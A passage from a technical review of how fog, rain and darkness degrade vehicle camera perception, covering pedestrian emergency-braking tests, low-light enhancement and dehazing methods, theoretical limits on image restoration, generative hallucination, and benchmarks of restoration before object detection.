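| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 24–28 |
| Honda Accord (2024) | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 7–11 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 9–15 |

The average of 60% depends heavily on which four cars AAA chose. The Camry warned at 20 to 23 metres by day and performed about as well at night. The Accord did worse at night. In daylight it stopped in every run and warned at 17 to 18 metres, about 1.6 seconds before it would have hit the dummy. At night it hit the dummy at full speed in two runs, and any warnings came less than a second before impact.

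These are late detections of the kind described in the braking example at the start, and a car travelling faster than 40 km/h would need more room to stop. At 80 km/h, with the same half-second delay and firm braking on a dry road, it needs 46 metres. At that distance, the upper edge of the low beam in the earlier example would be about 20 centimetres above the road. The Camry may well detect pedestrians more than 24 metres away, since such systems time their warnings by the seconds left before impact, but this test cannot show it.

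### Light and clothing

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, tested three 2023 SUVs. All three had cameras, and two also had radar. The researchers ran 167 night trials at 40 km/h, varying the lighting and a pedestrian dummy's clothes. The Subaru Forester hit the dummy in 2% of its trials, the Honda CR-V in 84% and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%.

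The table gives the average reduction in speed before impact for the Honda and the Mazda, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). A 100% reduction would mean no collision. The reflective strips were on black clothing, at the joints and along the limbs. Each figure is the average of at most six trials.

| Car and road lighting | Black clothing (%) | Reflective jacket (%) | Reflective strips (%) | White clothing (%) | Black clothing, high beams (%) |
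|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR-V, none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| CR-V, 10 lux | 9 | 0 | 0 | 95 | – |
| CR-V, 20 lux | 39 | 0 | 0 | 62 | – |
| CX-5, none | 30 | 53 | 0 | 38 | 68 |
| CX-5, 10 lux | 31 | 58 | 0 | 33 | – |
| CX-5, 20 lux | 84 | 62 | 0 | 32 | – |

More light helped both cars when the dummy wore black. High beams made a large difference, and so did 20 lux of street lighting, the level US federal guidance recommends at crossings.

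The Mazda slowed for a dummy in plain black on an unlit road but did not slow at all once the researchers added reflective strips, which return more light to the camera, so lack of light cannot explain this result. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the system may detect separate segments instead of a whole person. Alternatively, the strips may be so bright that the camera's processing darkens everything around them. Radar does not depend on visible light, so the sensitivity to lighting probably comes from the cameras. Brightening the image would not help a detector that fails to recognise a dummy that is already clearly visible.

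AAA also tested its dummy in the fluorescent, reflective clothing that American road workers wear. In daylight the four cars avoided it 95% of the time, according to *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025). At night the Camry avoided it in all five runs, while the Accord hit it at full speed and without a warning in all five.

These results make it harder to interpret official ratings. The CR-V had earned the second-highest rating, "advanced", in IIHS's own night test, where the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reports that four of the first 23 vehicles tested earned the top rating and more than half earned a basic rating or none. By March 2026, IIHS (2026) had given its highest overall award, which requires a "good" rating for avoiding pedestrians, to 45 models. That suggests real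 progress, but it does not show how the cars would respond to pedestrians in other clothes. Commercial vehicles are further behind. Marginal and poor ratings were common in the first pedestrian tests of cargo vans and work pickups, which IIHS (2026) published in October.

Crash records show a similar pattern for older cars. Vehicles with pedestrian braking had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than vehicles without it, but there was no difference at night on roads without streetlights, according to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022). These cars predate the improvements AAA measured.

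### Brightening curves

The simplest low-light enhancement applies one curve to every pixel. With brightness x on a scale from 0 to 1, gamma correction computes

y = x^γ,

where a γ below 1 brightens the image. With γ = 0.45, a dark value of 0.01 becomes 0.13 and a bright one of 0.9 becomes 0.95. In an 8-bit image, the four darkest levels, 0, 1, 2 and 3, become about 0, 21, 29 and 35. The image looks brighter, but the gaps between those levels contain nothing, because the camera had already rounded away the differences that would have filled them.

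Zero-DCE, from 2020, uses a network to choose the curve. The curve is

y = x + a x(1 − x),

with a between −1 and 1. For x = 0.1 and a = 0.8, y is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.172. One pass brightens only modestly, so Zero-DCE applies the curve eight times. If a stayed at 0.8, the pixel would reach 0.29 after the second pass, 0.45 after the third and 0.65 after the fourth. The network chooses a separate a for each pixel, colour and pass, so it can brighten a dark verge and leave a lit shop window nearly as it was.

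Zero-DCE trains without clean reference images. Its training penalises colour casts, regions whose average brightness is far from a target of 0.6, changes to the contrast between neighbouring regions, and abrupt changes in the curve parameter a from one pixel to the next. None of these penalties is designed to reduce noise.

If the night pedestrian's coat is at 0.1 and the background is at 0.064, the same proportion as 25 photons to 16, the difference is 0.036 and its noise is 0.031. One pass with a = 0.8 raises the coat to 0.172 and the background to 0.112. The difference grows to 0.060, but its noise grows to 0.051, so the ratio of difference to noise is still 1.2. Any smooth curve behaves this way when the noise is small, because it multiplies small differences by its slope at that brightness, whether they come from the scene or from noise.

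Brightening can still help a detector trained on clear daytime photographs, as dehazing can, because such a detector has rarely had to find a person in the range between 0.064 and 0.1.

In bright areas, however, the curve reduces local contrast. At x = 0.9 and a = 0.8, its slope is 0.36, which is a cut of almost two thirds. A single brightening curve for the whole image can therefore make a dark pedestrian easier to see while reducing contrast on a cyclist under a street lamp.

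Saturated pixels don't change, because if x = 1, then x(1 − x) is zero and y = 1 for every value of a. Gamma correction also maps 1 to 1. Other methods can turn the white disc of a headlamp grey, but the camera recorded the same value for the lamp and for the number plate lost in its glare, so no curve can separate them.

### Separating light from surfaces

Retinex methods take their name from a theory of colour vision that the inventor Edwin Land developed in the 1960s and 1970s. They treat each pixel as a product,

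I = R × L,

where L is the illumination falling on the surface and R is its reflectance, the share of that light it sends back. A coat with R = 0.2 under a street lamp with L = 0.8 gives I = 0.16. In the dark between lamps, with L = 0.1, it gives 0.02. If a program can estimate L, it can divide by it and recover 0.2 in both places.

As with haze, each measurement depends on more than one unknown. A pixel value of 0.02 could come from a dark coat in weak light or a pale coat in even weaker light. Most methods assume that illumination, L, varies smoothly across the scene, while reflectance changes abruptly at the edges of objects. A common first estimate of L is the highest of the three colour values at each pixel, smoothed over the surrounding pixels.

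Illumination on a night road often changes abruptly. For example, the upper edge of a low beam draws a sharp line between light and dark across a pedestrian's shins. A method that blurs L across this line underestimates the light just below it and overestimates the light just above, leaving a bright band on the shins and a dark one over the knees. If the method instead treats the line as a change in reflectance, the pedestrian's clothing appears to change from pale to dark there.

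Dividing the image by L also divides its noise by L, so the noise grows tenfold where L is 0.1. Dehazing magnifies noise in the same way when it divides by a small transmission.

Retinexformer, from 2023, deals with this explicitly. It handles an image in two steps:

1. A small network takes the image and its average over the three colours, and estimates a map of multipliers that would light every part evenly. Multiplying the image by this map brightens it and also amplifies its noise and colour errors.
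2. A U-shaped transformer repairs the brightened image. Features from the first step, which describe how well lit each area is, guide its attention, so that well-lit areas can help to restore dark ones.

Attention that compares every pair of positions becomes very slow for large images. Retinexformer instead compares whole feature channels, so its computation grows only in proportion to the number of pixels.

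Unlike Zero-DCE, Retinexformer learns from pairs of dark and well-exposed photographs. The best-known collection, LOL, has 500 pairs, mostly of indoor scenes, and only 15 are for testing. The photographers had to change the camera's settings between the two shots, so nothing in the scene could move. A network trained on these pairs can learn what noise looks like on furniture and walls, but the pairs include no headlights on a wet road or moving pedestrians.

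### Removing noise from raw data

Denoising improves the SNR by combining pixels that should have the same value. Averaging 16 such pixels raises the SNR from 4.3 to 17. This works on a uniform area such as a plain coat, but it blends a distant pedestrian 5 pixels wide with the road behind. Denoising networks are meant to average only along edges and among similar patches, but they have to find the edges in the same noisy image. When the contrast is no larger than the noise, a small pedestrian and a random cluster of bright pixels can look the same.

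Raw sensor data make the task easier. Noise in a raw image is nearly independent from pixel to pixel, and the formula above predicts its strength. When the image signal processor fills in the missing colours, it spreads the noise to neighbouring pixels and forms coloured blotches that are harder to tell from real texture. Raw data also keep faint differences in dark areas that conversion to 8 bits can erase.

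The best-known demonstration is *Learning to See in the Dark* (2018). Its network takes raw data, multiplies them by a chosen factor of up to 300 and produces a finished colour image, replacing most of the camera's own processing. It was trained on exposures as short as 1/30 of a second, paired with reference exposures of 10 or 30 seconds of the same scene. The long exposures collected more light, so they gave the network good examples of what to produce. A pedestrian crossing the scene during a 10-second exposure would leave only a faint smear, so these scenes also had to be still. The network also learns the noise of one particular sensor, so using it with another camera generally requires new pairs of short and long exposures.

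A vehicle can also combine several frames. Averaging four doubles the SNR without losing resolution, provided everything in the frames lines up. The crossing pedestrian in the blur example moves 3.75 pixels between frames, so a program has to estimate that movement from the noisy images before averaging them. Waiting for three more frames takes a tenth of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres.

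### Darkness made by computation

Labelled night images are scarce, so researchers often darken daytime photographs instead, usually by gamma correction with γ above 1. For example, IA-YOLO, a 2021 method that adjusts images for a detector, used random values of γ between 1.5 and 5. With γ = 3, a mid-grey of 0.5 becomes 0.125.

An enhancement network can almost perfectly undo artificial darkening that cubes each pixel value, because the cube root of 0.125 is 0.5. Only rounding loses information, mainly in the shadows, where a level of 30 out of 255 becomes 0.4 and rounds to zero. The original photograph was taken in daylight, with perhaps 5,000 photons behind that mid-grey and a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 70, which returns when the darkened image is brightened. A real night image with 25 photons has an SNR of only 4.3, and brightening does not raise it.

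The darkened image also keeps its daytime lighting. Daylight reaches near and distant objects alike and covers a pedestrian's whole body, while headlights leave distant objects dark and light a pedestrian's shins more than the coat. The darkened image also has no flare from oncoming headlights, and its short daytime exposure leaves little motion blur. A high score on such images shows that an enhancement method can reverse a brightness curve, which is easier than correcting the uneven light, flare and blur of a real night image.

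A better simulation converts the photograph back to linear sensor values and scales the light down. It then draws a random photon count for each pixel, adds read noise and runs the result through the camera's processing. This gets the noise roughly right but leaves out the headlights. Fang and colleagues made their dark training images with CycleGAN, a generative network that learns from unpaired examples to translate daytime photographs into night ones. It can add lamps and a convincing night sky, but its training doesn't tie the noise in a pixel to the number of photons that would have reached it.

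## What restoration cannot recover

At 50 metres in 50-metre fog, only a twentieth of the light reaches the camera unscattered (t = 0.05), so the pedestrian from the earlier example differs from the background by 2 brightness levels instead of 40. If the noise in each pixel is also 2 levels, dehazing the image by dividing by t restores the difference to 40 levels but raises the noise to 40 levels too. The signal-to-noise ratio stays at 1, even with exact values for t and the airlight.

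Noise of two levels is realistic. If a full pixel holds 10,000 electrons, as in the night example, and 255 levels span that range, one level is 39 electrons. A foggy pixel at 200 levels holds about 7,800 electrons, and its photon noise is √7,800, or about 88 electrons, which is 2.3 levels. In clear air, a dark coat at 50 levels would have 1.1 levels of noise. The fog removes 95% of the pedestrian's contrast and doubles the noise, because the veil adds photon noise, as flare does at night.

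The camera then rounds each value to a whole level, which acts like extra noise of about 0.29 levels. The squares add, so the total noise is √(2² + 0.29²) = 2.02 levels, and rounding hardly matters. It matters much more if the camera smooths the noise away first. For example, a background might be at 180.0 and a coat at 179.9. With 2 levels of noise, the two areas produce slightly different mixtures of 178s, 179s, 180s and so on, and averaging enough pixels could in principle reveal the difference. After smoothing, every pixel in both areas may round to 180, and then no later processing can separate them.

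### Small details disappear first

Averaging neighbouring pixels reduces noise, so a large object can survive fog that hides a small one. Treibitz and Schechner (2012), in *Resolution loss without imaging blur*, calculated how far this helps. With an averaging window matched to its size, the narrowest detail that a program can recover is

m = π / (2 arcsin(SNR / s)) pixels.

SNR is the difference between object and background divided by the noise in one pixel. Single pixels are recoverable if the SNR is above a threshold s, which sets how reliable the result must be. At s = 2.33, noise reverses an edge 5% of the time, making the darker side look lighter.

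The table applies this formula to the pedestrian in 50-metre fog, with 2 levels of noise and the simulated camera from *FogDrive*.

| Distance | Difference left (levels) | SNR per pixel | Narrowest recoverable detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 6.6 | 3.3 | 6 cm (one pixel) |
| 50 m | 2.0 | 1.0 | 33 cm |
| 75 m | 0.44 | 0.22 | 2.3 m |
| 100 m | 0.10 | 0.05 | 14 m |

At 50 metres, restoration can recover a pedestrian's torso but not the arms or lower legs, which are too narrow. This leaves an upright blur that could be a post. At 75 metres, the whole pedestrian is too small to recover, though a bus with the same contrast would still be large enough.

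Treibitz and Schechner show the same progression in photographs of a city in mist. After they stretched the contrast, the outline of a building 2 kilometres away was clear, but noise hid its windows. At 3.5 kilometres, noise hid whole buildings. In one of their calculations for haze, raising the camera's sensitivity from ISO 200 to ISO 800 made the smallest recoverable object five times larger.

Their formula covers only simple averaging. A denoising network that smooths along edges can do better, so the limits in the table are somewhat pessimistic, although Treibitz and Schechner expect the advantage to be small when the signal is very weak. But the limits also assume no error in t or the airlight, which makes them optimistic in that respect.

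*FogDrive* attributes the modest results of dehazing to this kind of loss, because a dehazer cannot restore what the fog erased. But its scores suggest that this loss was the smaller part of the problem. At 50 metres visibility, the best dehazing raised the mAP@0.5 of the detector trained on clear images from 0.27 to 0.44. A detector trained on that fog reached 0.65 without dehazing, close to the clear-weather score of 0.69, so most of the information needed to find the vehicles must have survived the fog. Real fog would probably erase more, because the equation that made *FogDrive*'s fog has no term for sensor noise. More would probably be lost for pedestrians too, because they are smaller than the vehicles it labels.

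### The data processing inequality

Information theory gives a more general limit. Let y be the fact of interest, such as whether a pedestrian is present, x the foggy image and z the restored image. The mutual information I(x, y) measures how much seeing x reduces the uncertainty about y. Since the restoration program computes z from x alone, the data processing inequality applies:

I(x, y) ≥ I(z, y).

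A restored image cannot contain more information about a pedestrian than the foggy original. In the extreme case, an empty road and a road with a pedestrian produce identical pixel values in fog. The restoration network then receives the same input for both scenes and cannot distinguish them.

A restoration network trained on thousands of clear streets learns what streets are usually like, but that knowledge is the same whether or not someone is standing in the street in front of the camera. Turgeman and Tirer (2025) note in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* that the inequality still holds for a denoiser trained on other images.

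Their Theorem 1 turns this into a statement about errors. An optimal classifier knows the true probability of each class given any image and always picks the most probable one. For two classes,

error of the optimal classifier on x ≤ error of the optimal classifier on z.

No preprocessing can lower the minimum error rate achievable from a foggy image. A classifier given the foggy image could run the restoration as its first step, so it could reach any decision that can be reached from the restored image.

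### Why processing can still help

Real classifiers learn from a limited number of labelled examples, so none is optimal. Turgeman and Tirer analysed how much this matters in a simple model with two classes. Each image is a list of d numbers, and the images of each class form a round Gaussian cloud. The separation S is the squared distance from the midpoint between the clouds to either centre, divided by the noise variance. With S = 4, the centres are four standard deviations apart.

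The classifier averages N labelled examples of each class to estimate the two centres, then assigns a new image to the nearer one. Its probability of error is approximately

Q( √S / √(1 + (d/(2S) + 1)/N + d/(4SN²)) ),

where Q(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds a. As N grows, the terms containing it vanish and the error falls to Q(√S), the error of the optimal classifier.

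The processing step reduces the d numbers to k and keeps the direction in which the two classes differ. With S = 4, d = 1,000 and N = 10, the argument of Q is 2/√14.2 = 0.53 and the error is 0.30. Reducing the data to k = 100 dimensions raises the argument to 2/√2.41 = 1.29 and lowers the error to 0.10.

| Labelled examples per class | Error, 1,000 dimensions | Error after reduction to 100 | Optimal classifier |
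|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.023 |
| 100 | 0.092 | 0.030 | 0.023 |
| 1,000 | 0.030 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

The reduction removes 900 dimensions that carry no information about the class, each of which had added a little error to the estimated centres. It adds no information. By Theorem 5, this kind of processing lowers the approximate error for every finite N when each class has the same number of examples.

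Turgeman and Tirer found a similar pattern with real networks. They added noise to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and trained a classifier on either the noisy images or denoised versions of them. Denoising reduced the error. The relative gain rose and then fell as the number of labelled images grew, and its peak was higher with weaker noise. That last result is discouraging for thick fog, where the signal is weakest. The denoiser had also trained on 15,000 clean images that the classifier never received, so the comparison did not strictly isolate the effect of processing.

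The Gaussian model leaves out most of what makes driving difficult. It has two classes that are equally common at test time and the same amount of noise everywhere, whereas a detector has to find several objects of unknown size and position, some in much thicker fog than others. Most importantly, the model's processing step preserves the difference between the classes by design, but nobody can guarantee that a dehazing network preserves the difference between a pedestrian and a post.

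This analysis does not apply to a detector trained only on clear images, which restoration can help by making foggy images more like the training ones. Turgeman and Tirer call this benefit trivial and exclude it, but detectors in a cascade are usually trained this way. In *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, dehazing generally improved the recall of a drone detector trained on clear images, but the results usually stayed below those for clear air.

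### Accuracy against realism

When fog has hidden part of a scene, a restoration network still has to output something there. Suppose it has hidden a patch of road completely, and in scenes like this one such a patch contains a pedestrian one time in ten. A pixel in the patch would be 60 with a pedestrian and 100 without. The network could output the average of the possibilities, output the most likely one, or draw one at random according to the odds. Over 1,000 such patches, 100 of them with a pedestrian, the results would be:

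| Output | Pixel value | Mean squared error | Pedestrians erased | Pedestrians invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Always 96 | 144 | A faint trace in every patch | A faint trace in every patch |
| Most likely | Always 100 | 160 | 100 | 0 |
| Random draw | 60 or 100 | 288 | 90 | 90 |

The average has the lowest error, and therefore the best PSNR, but its value of 96 does not occur in any real scene. The random draw produces pedestrians as often as they occur in reality, so its images look right as a group, but its error is twice that of the average. If pedestrians appeared in one patch in 1,000, the average would be 99.96, and both the average and the most likely output would show an empty road.

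Blau and Michaeli proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) that this conflict is general. Distortion is the average difference between restored images and the true ones. Perceptual quality is how closely the statistics of restored images as a group match those of real images, and therefore how hard the two are to tell apart. Below a certain level of distortion, a method can reduce distortion further only by making its images less realistic, whichever distortion measure is used.

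For squared error, they also proved that perfect realism never requires more than twice the lowest possible error, a loss of 3 decibels of PSNR. The random draw in the table is at this limit. By a formula that *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) restates from earlier work, going halfway to perfect realism adds only a quarter as much error as going all the way, which in the example is 36 instead of 144.

These are limits on the best possible methods. A poor restoration network is far from them, so it can improve on both counts at once. But the 3-decibel figure implies that a method could add nonexistent pedestrians or erase real ones in hidden areas and lose very little PSNR, which is a concern for the benchmarks.

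Blau and Michaeli showed experimentally that choosing the most probable image can erase content. They combined 54,000 images of handwritten digits with 5,400 blank ones, added noise, and looked for the most probable original. As the noise increased, the result was blank more often, although blanks made up only about a tenth of the collection. Every handwritten digit is slightly different, whereas all the blanks are the same, so a blank is the most probable single image. Pedestrians also vary in clothing, posture and size, while one stretch of empty road looks much like another. A restoration method that searches for the single most probable image would therefore tend to favour empty road even where pedestrians are fairly common.

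*Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result about reliability. It defines the inherent uncertainty of a restoration problem as a measure of the information permanently lost when the camera took the picture, and proves that a perfectly realistic restoration has at least twice that uncertainty. In the random draw, for instance, we don't know what was really in the patch, and the network's choice adds a second source of uncertainty.

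### Measuring hallucination

Hallucination usually means plausible detail in a restored image that was not in the scene. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) distinguishes visible artifacts, which a viewer can often spot in the restored image alone, from hallucinations that look reasonable and can be identified only by comparing the image with the true scene. Ordinary blur counts as neither. On a road, the plausible kind is worse because nothing in the image would lead a detector to give an invented pedestrian a low confidence score.

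The largest recent measurement concerns enlarged photographs, not bad weather. For *VHA* (2026), Ryou, Ha and colleagues shrank 90 photographs to a quarter of their width and enlarged them again with six generative methods. They asked 200 people to rate how much the 540 results differed in content from the originals, counting lost, altered and invented details but ignoring differences in sharpness. The table gives the rank correlation between several automatic scores and the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

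| Score | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.16 |
| SSIM | 0.01 |
| MUSIQ (no reference image) | −0.01 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.28 |
| VHA | 0.62 |
| VHA+ | 0.66 |

PSNR and SSIM were nearly useless for this purpose. In one example, PSNR was higher for a version in which a building had turned into a rock formation. VHA does better. It uses a model that handles images and text to generate questions about each picture and check whether the answers hold for both versions. VHA+ is a faster network that predicts the VHA score. VHA and VHA+ both need the original photograph, so a car could not use either while driving.

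*Hallucination Score* (2025) had found something similar: images that MUSIQ rated more highly tended to contain slightly more hallucination. The hallucination scores came from GPT-4o, which agreed with 11 human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. MUSIQ is therefore a doubtful basis for judging night dehazing, where the NTIRE organisers used it as one of their scores.

The evidence on dehazing itself is thinner. *ProDehaze* (2025) warns that images restored with large diffusion models may be inconsistent with the original scene, especially where the haze was severe. In *HazeFlux*, Liu, Xue and Vazquez-Corral (2026) adapted an image editor to remove haze. In the example they show, its first output looked far cleaner than the hazy photograph but differed more from the true scene in local structure. The editor works on a compressed version of the image, which loses fine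 detail, and the decoder that expands it does not restore that detail faithfully. They therefore feed the hazy photograph into the decoder as well, with a learned setting at each position that controls how much of it to use. This can preserve faint edges only if the camera recorded them.

*RealWeather* (2026), which changes the weather in driving scenes, tries to stop its model from inventing content by using instructions in the prompt. The prompt for removing fog forbids new buildings in areas the fog had hidden and tells the model to leave the foggy background as "clean, neutral sky". That may be sensible for making training images, but it would be dangerous in a vehicle because areas the camera could not see would look empty.

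The clearest measurement of harm to detection comes from blocked lenses. In *REVIVE*, Choudhry and Das (2026) simulated paint, stickers and mud on a car's camera. These hide the scene much as an opaque drop or snowflake does. A detector's recall was 0.588 on the unrepaired images. A program then chose a repair method for each kind of blockage, with a diffusion model among the options, and average recall per image fell to 0.304. A check that rejected bad repairs raised it to 0.608, but the check compared each repair with the clean image, which a car would not have. The paper does not separate invented objects from other faults in the repaired images, so hallucination may account for only part of the drop.

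### What does add information

The data processing inequality limits what a program can extract from one measurement, but a second measurement of the same scene can add information. In another of Choudhry and Das's tests, copying the hidden pixels from a perfectly aligned clean frame raised recall to 0.967. When they copied the pixels from a mismatched frame, recall was 0.586, about the same as with no repair. The 0.967 is an upper bound because a moving car never has a perfectly aligned frame, but an earlier frame can still show what a snowflake or a drop now hides.

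In fog, averaging sixteen aligned frames would raise the pedestrian's signal-to-noise ratio from 1 to 4. At 30 frames per second this takes about half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres. The pedestrian's contrast also grows from 2 levels to about 3 because there is less fog in between, but the car may need those 7 metres for braking.

Raw sensor data may add little in daytime fog if rounding is the only loss, because rounding raised the noise only from 2 to 2.02 levels. Raw data should help more at night, because the coat and background in the earlier example supplied 25 and 16 photons per pixel, both less than the 39 electrons that make up one level on a linear 8-bit scale.

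Radar can measure what a camera cannot in fog, because radar waves about 4 millimetres long pass almost unaffected through fog droplets, which are a hundred or more times smaller. *FogDrive* added radar to a detector that already used a camera and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In the densest fog, mAP@0.5 for three-dimensional boxes rose from 0.655 to 0.663, with similarly small gains in thinner fog. The simulated radar faced forwards, covered only 43% of the labelled vehicles, and did not record how strongly each object reflected the signal. The version with radar also seems to have trained for longer, so even this small gain may not come entirely from the radar.

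## What happens to detection when restoration runs first

Restoration adds no information about the scene, but it may still help a detector trained on clear images. Most experiments run one fixed detector on the original bad-weather images and on restored versions, then compare the scores. Restoration usually raises the score in synthetic fog, but in real fog and rain the gains have mostly been under one point of mAP, and many methods have made detection worse.

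### Early tests on haze and rain

Pei and colleagues ran an early systematic test in 2018, on classification rather than detection. They added haze at five densities to Caltech-256, a collection of 30,607 photographs in 257 classes, and then applied eight dehazing methods to the hazy photographs. The accuracies given earlier come from AlexNet, an early classification network. In the heaviest haze, the best dehazing method recovered 42% of the accuracy AlexNet had lost, and training AlexNet on equally hazy photographs recovered 60%.

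Dehazing both the training and the test photographs gave about the same accuracy as dehazing neither. This held for two deeper networks and for a collection of 4,610 real hazy photographs from the web. Dehazing seems to help little once a classifier has adapted to haze.

Pei and colleagues also ranked the eight methods by accuracy and by image scores. Across the five haze densities, the rank correlation between accuracy and PSNR ranged from −0.31 to 0.36. For SSIM it ranged from −0.52 to 0.69, with the two highest values in the two heaviest hazes. With only eight methods, a correlation must reach about 0.74 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so none of these values establishes a link. The classifiers were also retrained on each method's output, which may hide differences that a fixed classifier would show. Human judgement was no better a guide, since one of the deeper networks did about equally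 well on 1,285 images that looked well dehazed and 1,285 that looked badly dehazed.

These photographs mostly show one large object, which is much easier to recognise than a distant cyclist. In *Single Image Deraining*, Li, Araujo and colleagues (2019) used images closer to what a driving system sees. They drew boxes around the objects in 2,495 rainy images from cameras in moving cars and 2,048 from traffic surveillance cameras, ran five deraining networks on the images, and passed the results to four detectors trained on ordinary photographs. The table gives mAP in per cent, with the range across the five networks.

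| Detector | Driving, untouched | Driving, derained | Surveillance, untouched | Surveillance, derained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 16.5 | 15.6–23.4 | 22.7 | 18.0–21.4 |
| YOLOv3 | 27.8 | 23.8–26.7 | 23.3 | 18.7–21.8 |
| SSD-512 | 17.7 | 16.7–17.1 | 8.2 | 7.1–8.3 |
| RetinaNet | 23.9 | 19.3–21.7 | 12.8 | 9.4–10.9 |

In 35 of the 40 combinations, detection scored lower than it did on the untouched rainy images. Three of the five exceptions used Faster R-CNN on the driving images, where it started with the lowest score of the four detectors. The other two used SSD-512 and gained 0.1 points or less.

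Eleven raters preferred CGAN, a generative adversarial network, on images with rain streaks and placed it second on images with rain and mist. But its output gave the lowest detection score of the five networks in six of the eight tests.

But the study's design may have made deraining look worse than it is. Li and colleagues describe the driving images as closest to drops on the lens and the surveillance images as closest to rain with mist. Yet they report using networks trained on rain with mist for the driving images and on lens drops for the surveillance images. Unless this is an error in the text, each network had to remove a kind of rain it was not trained on. Matching the training to the images might have reduced the losses, though even WeatherNet, the 2026 mixed-weather network described earlier, gained only 0.7 points on real rainy surveillance images.

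### The same methods in synthetic and real fog

The most useful experiment for driving is the benchmark by Aryashad and colleagues, because it tests the same methods on both synthetic and real fog. They kept the detector, YOLOv11l (the large version of a widely used model), and the segmentation network, Mask2Former, fixed. Before running these networks, they processed the images in 34 ways, 24 of which chain a filter and a dehazing network.

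The synthetic test images come from Foggy Cityscapes, and the real ones are the fog images in ACDC. Aryashad and colleagues chose a synthetic fog density with a visibility of about 300 metres because it looked closest to the real fog. The table leaves out the chains. CLAHE is a filter that stretches contrast separately in each small region of the image, and multi-scale Retinex is one based on the Retinex idea. MITNet and FocalNet are dehazing networks. Nano Banana, like Flux, is a general image editor.

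| Processing before the detector | Synthetic fog, mAP (%) | Real fog, mAP (%) | Real fog, PQ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.95 | 37.32 | 48.5 |
| DehazeFormer, trained on the synthetic fog | 25.57 | 35.63 | 44.5 |
| DehazeFormer, generic | 23.79 | 38.04 | 48.0 |
| FocalNet | 23.53 | 37.27 | 48.0 |
| MITNet | 22.51 | 28.32 | 31.5 |
| CLAHE | 23.83 | 37.73 | 47.0 |
| Dark channel prior | 23.69 | 35.08 | 43.0 |
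| Multi-scale Retinex | 23.18 | 33.46 | 44.5 |
| Flux, long prompt | 23.76 | 37.78 | 46.6 |
| Flux, short prompt | 23.06 | 29.47 | 43.2 |
| Nano Banana, short prompt | 19.41 | 23.48 | 39.8 |
| Clear images | 25.60 | – | – |

The synthetic fog in Foggy Cityscapes lowered the detector's score by 2.65 points, and a DehazeFormer trained on that fog recovered all but 0.03 points of that loss. In real fog, the same network lowered the score by 1.69 points, a drop that testing only on Foggy Cityscapes would have missed.

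The other methods show a similar gap between synthetic and real fog. In synthetic fog, 28 of the 34 pipelines improved detection over the untouched images. In real fog, only six did, by at most 0.72 points, and none improved segmentation. MITNet lowered mAP by 9 points, and applying the dark channel prior before MITNet reduced it to 6.5%.

Even in synthetic fog, the specially trained DehazeFormer recovered a much smaller share of the lost performance in segmentation than in detection. On a scale where clear images score 100, fog lowered panoptic quality to 57.9 and DehazeFormer raised it to 74.4, recovering 39% of the loss.

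CLAHE gained 0.41 points in real fog in tests by Aryashad and colleagues, although they write that none of the filters carries its improvement over to real fog. Among the single networks, only the generic DehazeFormer gained more, and CLAHE was the fastest method they timed. Their results give little support to their claim that the order of a chain matters. In synthetic fog, running DehazeFormer before CLAHE gave 24.45%, against 24.10% for the reverse. In real fog, the two orders gave 37.98% and 37.97%.

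### Prompts, ratings and detection scores

The wording of the prompt mattered far more in real fog than in synthetic fog. On the real images, Flux scored 37.78% with the long prompt and 29.47% with the short one, but on the synthetic images the two scores were within a point of each other. Both sets of edits had to fit the editor's lower resolution, so resizing is unlikely to explain the 8-point gap. However, each prompt produced only one edit per image, and an image editor can give a different result each time.

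Resizing complicates the comparison between the editors and everything else because it can shift objects by a few pixels. Some of Nano Banana's loss could come from these shifts, and Flux's score might understate its performance. But the shifts would also be a problem in a vehicle, because its planner needs the pedestrian's correct position.

Aryashad and colleagues asked GPT-5 and a group of people to rate, from 0 to 5, how easily a detector would find the objects in restored Foggy Cityscapes images. Flux with the long prompt received 4.22 from GPT-5 and 4.12 from the people, while the generic DehazeFormer received 2.18 and 1.95. Although both rated Flux's images much higher, the actual detector scored almost the same on the two sets, with 23.76% on Flux's images and 23.79% on DehazeFormer's.

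### How far to trust the real-fog results

The real-fog test uses ACDC's fog validation set, which has only 100 images, and the mAP averages up to seven classes. If the average precision of one class rose by five points and the other six stayed the same, mAP would rise by 0.71, about as much as it did with the generic DehazeFormer. For a rare class such as buses, finding one or two more objects could produce that five-point rise. The losses of 8 or 9 points are much harder to attribute to chance.

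It is also unclear how much detection accuracy dehazing could have recovered. ACDC has no labelled clear version of each foggy image, so the benchmark has no clear-weather score for the real scenes. If the real fog lowered the detector's score about as much as the synthetic fog did, the generic DehazeFormer recovered roughly a quarter of the loss. If ACDC's fog was milder, as the small losses that Mahin and colleagues measured might suggest, it recovered a larger share.

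The benchmark used only one detector, so it is unclear whether the ranking would hold for another. Li and colleagues' rain results are a reason to doubt it. On the same driving images, CGAN raised Faster R-CNN's score by 6.9 points and lowered YOLOv3's by 4.1.

It is also unclear what data the generic DehazeFormer was trained on. Aryashad and colleagues name RS-Haze, a set of remote-sensing images, in one place and describe "diverse outdoor datasets" in another, so it is hard to tell why this version did better in real fog than the one trained on street scenes.

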